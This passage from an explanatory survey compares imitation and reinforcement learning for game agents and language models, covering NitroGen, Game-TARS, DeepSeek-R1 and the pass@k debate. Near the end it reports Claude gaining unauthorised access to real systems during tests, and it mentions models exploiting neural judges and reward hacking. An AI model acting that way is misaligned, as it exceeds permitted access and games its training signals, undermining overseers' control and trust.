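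Commercial video games seldom come with a simulator or a score that a program can read. *Pixels to Play* (2025) points out that RL requires developers to modify a game to extract its reward, so it is usually confined to one game. But people play thousands of games, and many post videos of themselves playing.

Magne and colleagues at NVIDIA and several universities found a way to read the player's inputs from some of those videos instead of guessing them as VPT had. Some players show a picture of their gamepad in a corner of the screen that lights up the buttons they press. The practice began among speedrunners, who try to finish games as fast as possible, and has spread to casual players. The researchers collected 71,000 hours of such videos and trained a network to read the buttons and joysticks. It read the buttons correctly in 96% of frames. They hid the gamepad picture from the agent,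 which might otherwise have learned to copy the buttons from the screen.

They also discarded any stretch in which the player was inactive more than half the time, since an earlier version of the agent had learned mostly to do nothing. This left 40,000 hours from more than 1,000 games, or about four and a half years of continuous play. Unlike Gato's filter, this one did not use scores or wins. NitroGen therefore comes closer than Gato to an agent built without reinforcement at any stage, though many of the people it copied were skilled players trying to win.

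NitroGen, trained by cloning alone and not tuned for individual games, completed a fair share of 30 tasks across 10 games. It did about as well in levels generated afresh each time as in fixed ones it might have memorised. The scores are rough because there were only 15 attempts per game, so each attempt counts for almost 7 percentage points. The game paused while the network computed. NitroGen reacts to a single frame and cannot plan ahead or follow instructions. Magne and colleagues suggest RL as a later step but did not try it.

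*Game-TARS* (2025), from ByteDance, uses human play that takes more work to collect. The company had people describe their thoughts aloud at least three times a minute as they played, and recorded the screen, keyboard, mouse and voice together. Combined with other data, these recordings provided 526 billion tokens for pretraining, close to the 524 billion Gato was trained on. However, the Game-TARS network had already been trained on images and text.

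In recordings of human play, small delays could make a key press appear in the log after its effect was already visible on the screen. A network trained on this would learn to recognise what the player had just done instead of deciding what to do next. ByteDance corrected the timing by tracking the mouse cursor from frame to frame.

People also hold keys down for a long time, so more than 90% of actions in the recordings were repeats of the one before. A network can predict almost all of these by copying its last action, and it then learns little about when to change. ByteDance therefore multiplied the loss at each step by

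$$\omega_t=\gamma^{\,k_t-1},\qquad \gamma=\tfrac12$$

where $k_t$ counts how many steps in a row the player has taken the same action. A new action gets a weight of 1, the first repeat gets ½, and the next gets ¼. Ten steps of walking forward then contribute about as much as two fresh decisions.

One training stage in *Game-TARS* is called "reinforcement fine-tuning", but it is filtered imitation, because the reward comes from matching a human player's actions instead of from a game score. The network first predicts the player's actions without any written reasoning. Where a prediction is wrong, the network writes candidate thoughts and predicts an action from each. The program keeps only the thoughts that lead to the player's action, and the network trains on those.

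*Game-TARS* reports roughly twice the success rate of the previous best model in Minecraft. Its results also suggest that cloning has improved considerably since VPT. JARVIS-VLA, a more recent model built on an image-and-text network, averaged 30.0% on the benchmark's tasks in the game world, compared with 6.0% for VPT. It averaged 25.1% on tasks that use menus, compared with 0.8%, and 18.5% in combat, compared with 3.6%. Larger networks, better pretraining and more data all contributed to the improvement, so these results don't show how much each one mattered.

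Developers can also write the experts as programs, like the BabyAI bot that Gato copied. *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026) describes an automated pipeline that creates whole games to exercise chosen skills, rejects those that are trivial or that a player could win while ignoring the instructions, and records scripted teachers playing the rest. An agent then learns to imitate the teachers. If this scales, developers could have plentiful demonstrations without human players or RL in the game the agent will play. Each generated game still requires a program that can succeed at it, but that program is much easier to write when the pipeline also writes the game's rules.

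DeepMind's SIMA 2, an agent for 3D virtual worlds built on the company's Gemini model, moves back towards learning from reward. According to *SIMA 2* (2025), Gemini can invent tasks in an unfamiliar world and rate the agent's attempts, and the agent learns new skills from those ratings. This addresses the difficulty raised by *Pixels to Play*, since nobody has to extract a score from the game, but the agent's progress then depends on how accurate Gemini's ratings are.

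### Does breadth now help on new tasks?

Gato's transfer results were mixed, and its critics wanted to see a broad model outperform a narrower one trained with the same resources. Szot and colleagues ran a test very close to this. They trained one copy of a small image-and-text network with 500 million weights on all of GEA's domains and another on a single domain, with the same number of updates for each.

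| Domain | Trained on all domains | Trained on this domain only |
|---|---|---|
| Habitat Pick | 57.0 | 54.5 |
| CALVIN (simulated robot arm) | 48.0 | 35.5 |
| Procgen | 24.5 | 23.7 |
| AndroidControl (phone apps) | 50.5 | 48.9 |
| BabyAI | 84.7 | 82.1 |

The broad network won in all five domains, which Gato did not do against its specialists. But Szot and colleagues used only about 200 test episodes for each benchmark, and with so few, a gap of 2 or 3 points could easily be chance. Only the 12.5-point gain on CALVIN stands out clearly. CALVIN is also the domain where the rest of the data was most relevant, since GEA's training includes a lot of other robot-arm data. Szot and colleagues attribute the smaller gains in Procgen and phone apps to a lack of similar data in the rest of the training set.

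Pretraining on images and text made a much greater difference. When Szot and colleagues started the same network from random weights, its score fell from 57.0 to 9.0 in Habitat Pick and from 48.0 to zero in CALVIN. Most of the benefit came from pretraining the part that processes images. With only that part pretrained, the network scored 34.5 in Habitat Pick and did as well as the fully pretrained network in Procgen. Pretraining only the language part helped little, except with phone apps, where it raised the score from 14.1 to 26.4.

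Such pretraining had not helped Gato with the two new tasks that used only sensor readings. GEA works from images, and its results agree with Sourbut's guess that most of the benefit would come from learning to process images.

To test transfer between games, Magne and colleagues left one game out of NitroGen's training, then fine-tuned the network on a limited amount of play from that game. They compared it with an identical network trained from scratch on that play alone, using the same amount of computing as the fine-tuning. Pretraining improved task completion by an average of 25% in a 3D action role-playing game and by 10% in a dungeon game seen from above. These gains are relative, so a 25% improvement would raise task completion from, say, 40% to 50%.

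The benefit also depended on the skill. With 30 hours of play from the role-playing game, pretraining improved combat by 52% and navigation by 25%, but mechanics unique to that game by only 5%. Combat and navigation are similar across many games, and NitroGen's data contains more 3D action games than any other type. The evidence comes from only two games, but it is encouraging compared with Gato's failure to transfer anything useful to Boxing, and it fits the argument that Gato's games varied too little.

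*Game-TARS* reports a larger form of transfer. ByteDance's agent performed close to the level of first-time human players in unfamiliar 3D web games, and it beat the general-purpose models of the time, including GPT-5, in first-person shooting tests. It controls every game through the same basic keyboard and mouse movements. With less than 10 billion tokens of training data, this approach did no better than more specialised controls, but it gained an advantage with large-scale training across many games and other computer tasks. Gato's defenders had predicted this, though ByteDance's comparison with earlier Minecraft specialists did not hold the amount of data or the size of the network constant.

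Agents with different abilities can also share training data. In *Making Universal Policies Universal*, Hoepner, Kuric and van Hoof (2025) created versions of the BabyAI player with different sets of moves, including one that can step diagonally. They trained one network on recordings from six of these players to predict the next few screens on the way to a goal. A small separate network for each player then predicted which of that player's moves would produce those screens. Pooling the data improved task completion by up to 42% over training on one player's recordings. The method also transferred better than direct imitation with a separate output layer for each player. Gato's training loss excluded the prediction of observations, which is the part of this method that different agents can share.

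Mixing training data can still hurt performance when the actions have little in common. *OmniActor* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) combined recordings of people using screens with recordings of a robot arm, and found that the mixed network did worse than networks trained on either alone. In the early layers, which process images and instructions, the two kinds of data pushed the weights in similar directions, but in the later layers, which produce the actions, they often conflicted.

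Yang and colleagues then let the two kinds of task share the early layers and gave each its own later layers. With this change, the combined agent outperformed both single-domain versions. The design builds in the kind of separation that Sourbut suspected Gato had learned by itself. To select the right layers in OmniActor, it must be specified in advance whether a task involves a screen or a robot.

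A robot with a narrow job may not need a general model. In an experiment with a UR5 industrial robot arm, *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compared large pretrained VLAs with a small cloning network trained on the same recordings of scripted motions. The small network followed the motion more steadily and coherently. The experiment tested how well each network reproduced a familiar movement, which favors a specialist, and did not test new objects or instructions. But for a factory that needs one repeated movement, the result supports the old objection that a specialist is often cheaper and better.

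Most of these gains were also on new versions of familiar problems. GEA's tests changed the house, the objects' positions or the wording of an instruction, and NitroGen needed hours of recorded play from each new game. Szot and colleagues acknowledge that GEA cannot control arbitrary new bodies or act in arbitrary new environments without further training.

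## What have language-model agents shown about imitation and reward?

The broadest agents of 2026 are language models that work on computers. A program gives the model a task in words, runs the searches or commands that the model writes, and adds the results to the text the model reads next. Gato worked in much the same loop, but it produced joystick moves and torques instead of written commands. Language models get far more pretraining than Gato did, and developers then train them with both imitation and reinforcement, so these agents are the largest test so far of what each method contributes.

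### What pretraining and supervised tuning supply

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides one of the most detailed public records of a language model's training, with scores for each stage. R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, is no longer among the strongest models. Its starting point, DeepSeek-V3-Base, has 671 billion weights and had learned only to predict text, from 14.8 trillion tokens. This base model already answered 87.1% of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. After all the later training, R1 answered 90.8% correctly, so nearly all of this knowledge came from pretraining.

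A base model continues text but does not reliably do what a user asks. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is behaviour cloning: it trains the model to reproduce examples of good replies. DeepSeek tuned its base model on a few thousand examples of reasoning in a conversational style, and the model's score on IF-Eval, a test of following precise instructions, rose from 58.6% to 71.7%.

Tuned models can also make some use of tools they haven't been trained on. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model, a search command and explained it in the prompt. Some questions needed two linked searches, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. With no training on the command, the model answered 77 of 100 such questions correctly at least once in 64 attempts at each.

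### What reinforcement changed

DeepSeek also trained a version called R1-Zero from the same base model, using reinforcement learning without supervised tuning. R1-Zero had to write out its reasoning before answering problems in mathematics, coding or logic. A program rewarded it for correct answers and for using the required format, but the reasoning itself was not graded. Guo and colleagues avoided neural networks as judges on these tasks because they had found that a model learns to exploit such judges during long training.

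For each question, R1-Zero wrote 16 answers. The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), scored answer $i$ against the others:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$. Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and the rest less likely. If 4 of the 16 are correct and all have the right format, each correct answer gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, their rewards are equal and the model has nothing to learn from the question. The base model therefore has to succeed occasionally before reinforcement can help. This may be why early attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion weights failed to improve on competition problems, while larger ones improved a great deal.

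R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, writing 16 answers to each of 32 questions per step, or about 5.3 million answers in all. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek-V3, tuned from the same base model in the conventional way, scored 39.2%. R1-Zero's answers also grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, although it was shown no examples of this during the reinforcement stage.

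| Test | Base model | After a few thousand examples (imitation) | R1-Zero (reinforcement only) | Final R1 (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 87.1 | 89.1 | 88.8 | 90.8 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 58.6 | 71.7 | 46.6 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 15.6 | 59.0 | 77.9 | 79.8 |

Reinforcement improved little beyond what the program could check. R1-Zero followed instructions worse than the base model and mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. DeepSeek made the final R1 with two rounds of supervised tuning, each followed by reinforcement. It used a neural judge for qualities such as helpfulness, but only in the last 400 steps, because longer use encouraged the model to exploit the judge.

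The 59.0% in the table shows that imitation alone can raise a mathematics score substantially. But Guo and colleagues say they used reasoning discovered by R1-Zero to train other models, so those few thousand examples may partly result from reward.

### R1's students and Gato

For the second round of supervised fine-tuning, DeepSeek had a version of R1 partly trained by reinforcement learning write several answers to each problem, and kept only the correct ones, about 600,000 in all. It added some 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks. It then used the full set to train six smaller open models, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, by supervised fine-tuning alone.

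The procedure closely matches Gato's. The teacher was trained by reinforcement, its recordings were filtered for success, and the student learned to predict the next token without reward. Correct answers correspond to the high-return episodes that Gato copied.

R1's students came much closer to their teacher than Gato came to its Atari experts. The 32-billion-weight student scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, against R1's 79.8%, and it reached 87% of R1's score on both a graduate-level science test and a coding test. Unlike Gato, the students were already capable language models before they were trained on R1's output, and they copied one teacher instead of hundreds. That output also included the reasoning that led to each answer, while Gato's Atari data recorded the experts' moves without the reasons for them.

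As the theory of imitation would suggest, none of the students beat R1 on any of the five tests for which Guo and colleagues give both scores. A majority vote over 64 answers raised the 32-billion-weight student's AIME score to 83.3%, above R1's average for a single answer, but R1 reached 86.7% when it also used majority voting.

DeepSeek then tested whether a small model could learn without the teacher. It trained the same 32-billion-parameter base model with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps.

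| Test | Reinforcement only | Imitation of R1 only |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 |

Imitation did better than reinforcement learning on every test and needed much less computing power, not counting what it took to train the teacher model. So a developer with access to a strong model is often better off copying it. Guo and colleagues still expected that going beyond human intelligence might need stronger base models and more reinforcement learning, since someone has to train the first teacher.

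### Does reinforcement add abilities or bring them out?

R1-Zero's rise from 15.6% to 77.9% could mean that it learned to solve new problems, or that it now solved reliably what the base model solved only now and then. The usual way to tell these apart is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

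$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model solves problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After reinforcement, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 11% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the reinforced model would solve only A.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared several base models, from 7 to 32 billion weights, with versions that other teams had trained by reinforcement on checkable answers, known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The reinforced models always solved more problems when given one attempt at each. As the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models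 caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9% more than its reinforced version when both had 128 attempts at each problem. In the team's own training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

A model given enough attempts may guess the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. In one set of 25 problems that the base model rarely solved, 24 had at least one solution with sound reasoning. They found the same pattern in programming, where passing every test by luck is nearly impossible. They also measured the probability the base model assigned to the reinforced model's solutions and found that the base model was already likely to write solutions of that kind,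 though they checked only two problems.

In this comparison, distillation, a form of imitation, widened the range of problems a model could solve, unlike reinforcement. A 7-billion-parameter student of R1 solved more problems than its base model no matter how many attempts both were given. But the student was copying a model nearly a hundred times its size, so its gains could have come from R1's reinforcement, the greater knowledge of R1's base model, or both.

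Solving a problem once in 256 attempts is also of limited use unless something can pick out the right attempt. Tests can do that for code, but an agent that has sent an email or deleted a file can't take it back and try again. Reliability on the first attempt is therefore a large part of an agent's competence, and nobody in this dispute denies that reinforcement improves it.

Several replies question whether pass@k measures the right thing. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes counting an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct, and argues that reinforcement does promote correct reasoning. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks individual problems instead of the total. The study took the problems that a base model had failed 256 times and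 retested them after each pass through the training data. A fair number became solvable, including some from a benchmark outside the training set. As training continued, the model became unable to solve a growing number of other problems, which hid the gains in the total.

Some of those new successes could be luck. If the base model solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average, it has a 60% chance of failing 256 attempts in a row, and then a 40% chance of solving the problem in the next 256 without any training. The result of a second experiment is harder to attribute to luck. When the researchers restricted the updates to problems the model had failed in all eight attempts, the share solved within 256 attempts rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

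*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. A long solution succeeds only if every step does. Suppose a model gets each step right 80% of the time and a problem takes 30 independent steps. The model will solve the problem in $0.8^{30}\approx 0.12\%$ of attempts. If practice on easier problems raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, the rate becomes $0.95^{30}\approx 21\%$. The model has learned no new kind of step, yet it can now solve a problem that had seemed too hard for it. Whether this counts as a new ability depends partly on how the term is defined, but the improvement would matter a great deal to anyone using the model.

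*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) treats the losses as a fault that better training can reduce. Its method protects rare correct solutions while reinforcement strengthens the common ones, and most of its advantage came from preserving the ability to solve problems that the base model could sometimes solve. The method does not create solutions the base model lacks, and the paper recommends other tools for that, including distillation and search.

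### A test with an agent

Yue and colleagues suggested that their models might have failed to learn anything new because they never interacted with an environment over several turns. Zhai and colleagues tested this with their search agent. They trained one copy by reinforcement on 200 questions and another to imitate 200 expert searches, built from human annotations of the same questions. Every model then had 64 attempts at each test question, with up to five searches per attempt.

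| Questions solved at least once, out of 100 | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two linked searches | 77 | 73 | 81 |
| Two separate searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Mathematics, without search | 84 | 89 | 84 |

On the linked searches, the copy trained by reinforcement gained five questions and lost one, while the copy trained by imitation lost more than it gained. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement expands what an agent can do when each step depends on the last. But the numbers are small, and a change of a few questions is weak evidence. In mathematics, which neither copy was trained on, the reinforced copy also gained three problems and lost three. The direct comparison is more convincing, because the reinforced copy solved nine linked questions that the imitation-trained copy did not, while the imitation-trained copy solved only one that the reinforced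 copy did not.

The two copies saw the same questions, but the reinforced copy had more experience with them. The imitator had one demonstration for each question, while the reinforced copy made eight attempts at each question in ten rounds of training, or about 16,000 attempts. Zhai and colleagues also found that reinforcement mostly favoured strategies the model already had, and that it improved how the agent used the information it found more than how it chose what to search for. These findings fit the view that reinforcement sharpened the agent's steps better than the view that it invented a strategy.

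### Does imitation only memorise?

A separate dispute is about what happens when the rules of a task change. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained an 11-billion-weight image-and-text model on two tasks, using either supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a form of imitation, or reinforcement learning (RL). In a card game, the model had to combine the values of four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model trained with compass directions and was tested with "left" and "right". Both methods started from the same lightly tuned model and used the same amount of computing power.

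| Changed rule | Before | After more imitation | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card game, with images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, in text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, with images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

The card-game figures are success rates, and the navigation figures are the share of correct steps. After imitation training, the model could barely navigate under the new rule. Reinforcement improved results on every task, though by only about 3 points in the card game. It helped much more when the task looked different but the rules stayed the same. When models trained on routes in New York were tested in other cities, reinforcement raised the score from 16.7% to 77.8%, while the score of the model trained by imitation fell to 11.1%.

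Reinforcement could not do this without imitation. When Chu and colleagues skipped the initial supervised tuning, every run failed because the model rambled and the program could not find an answer to score. Reinforcement also failed when the model had already had too much imitation training. The reinforced model also benefited from a checker that responded to each wrong answer and let it try again. It gained about 6 points on the changed card game with ten rounds of checking, but only half a point with one.

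Later work attributes the failure more to the training examples than to the method. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, traced much of it to instructions that never varied in training, because a model that has always seen the same rule learns to ignore it. When they varied the instructions and included written reasoning in the examples, imitation matched or beat reinforcement on their tests, including problems harder than those in training. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) notes that Chu and colleagues had trained their imitation model without long written reasoning.

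The amount of data matters too. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, found that imitation generalised as well as reinforcement when both had the same total budget of attempts, and better when the examples also came from a good mix of sources. The claim in the title of Chu and colleagues' paper is therefore too broad. An agent that imitates a narrow set of examples memorises them, as Gato did when its Atari training failed to help with Boxing, but this need not happen when the examples are varied.

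However, Hou and colleagues' comparison counts correct attempts, so it is better evidence for replacing reinforcement with filtered behaviour cloning than for doing without a reward signal.

### How laboratories train agents in 2026

The leading laboratories use all of these methods together. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits its flagship model of September 2026 to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. OpenAI's safety documentation attributes Astra's better alignment to changes ranging from the mix of pretraining data to the grading of answers during reinforcement learning. The company also told reporters that this was its largest training run, on more than 100,000 graphics processors, and the first in which other models played a significant part in supervising training (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

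Laboratories also see much of the danger in reinforcement training. In August 2026, OpenAI described its internal use of frontier models and its frontier reinforcement runs as the workloads it had considered the highest-risk. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company reported in July that its model Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during misconfigured security tests. Anthropic then paused its higher-risk reinforcement environments for several weeks, according to OODA Loop. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the pauses gave Anthropic time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen the barriers around its test systems. Most reinforcement training has since resumed.

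A reinforcement environment is a set of tasks with a way of scoring them, and a flaw in the scoring can reward behaviour nobody wanted. This risk, known as reward hacking, made imitation attractive to people worried about safety. The laboratories have accepted the risk and are trying to manage it. Anthropic says that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance, and that it has renewed its efforts to repair or remove environments that encourage bad behaviour.

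Agents trained in this way can complete long tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes skilled humans. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the limit of what its tasks can reliably measure.

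### Practice and necessity

The laboratories' accounts show that developers did not get their best agents from pretraining alone, and that they kept using reinforcement learning even when it caused serious problems. Reward is therefore useful, but the accounts give little evidence about whether it is necessary, because they list what went into a model without measuring what each part contributed.

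If Yue and colleagues are right, from their research on smaller models, that the base model can already produce most correct solutions, reward serves to find them. A developer could instead find them by filtering, then train the model to imitate them. Reinforcement in the narrow sense might then be replaceable, but on present evidence the replacement still needs a checker, or a teacher model trained with one. Without either, a developer would have to rely on examples of human work. Guo and colleagues doubted that these would be enough, because people often leave out the checking and rethinking when they write up a solution. Better records of how people work might answer that objection, and training an agent on them at the scale of today's models would be a fair test of whether they do.

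That test is becoming harder to run on uncontaminated data. DeepSeek found that it had unintentionally included some web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models in its base model's training data. A model trained only to predict today's web therefore partly imitates systems that learned from reward. To rule out copying from earlier reasoning models, Guo and colleagues repeated their reinforcement experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model. Reinforcement brought it to 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for the conventionally tuned version. So reinforcement can produce this kind of reasoning without an earlier reasoning model to copy. Nobody can now run the matching imitation experiment on a new copy of the web, because it would already contain reasoning models' answers.
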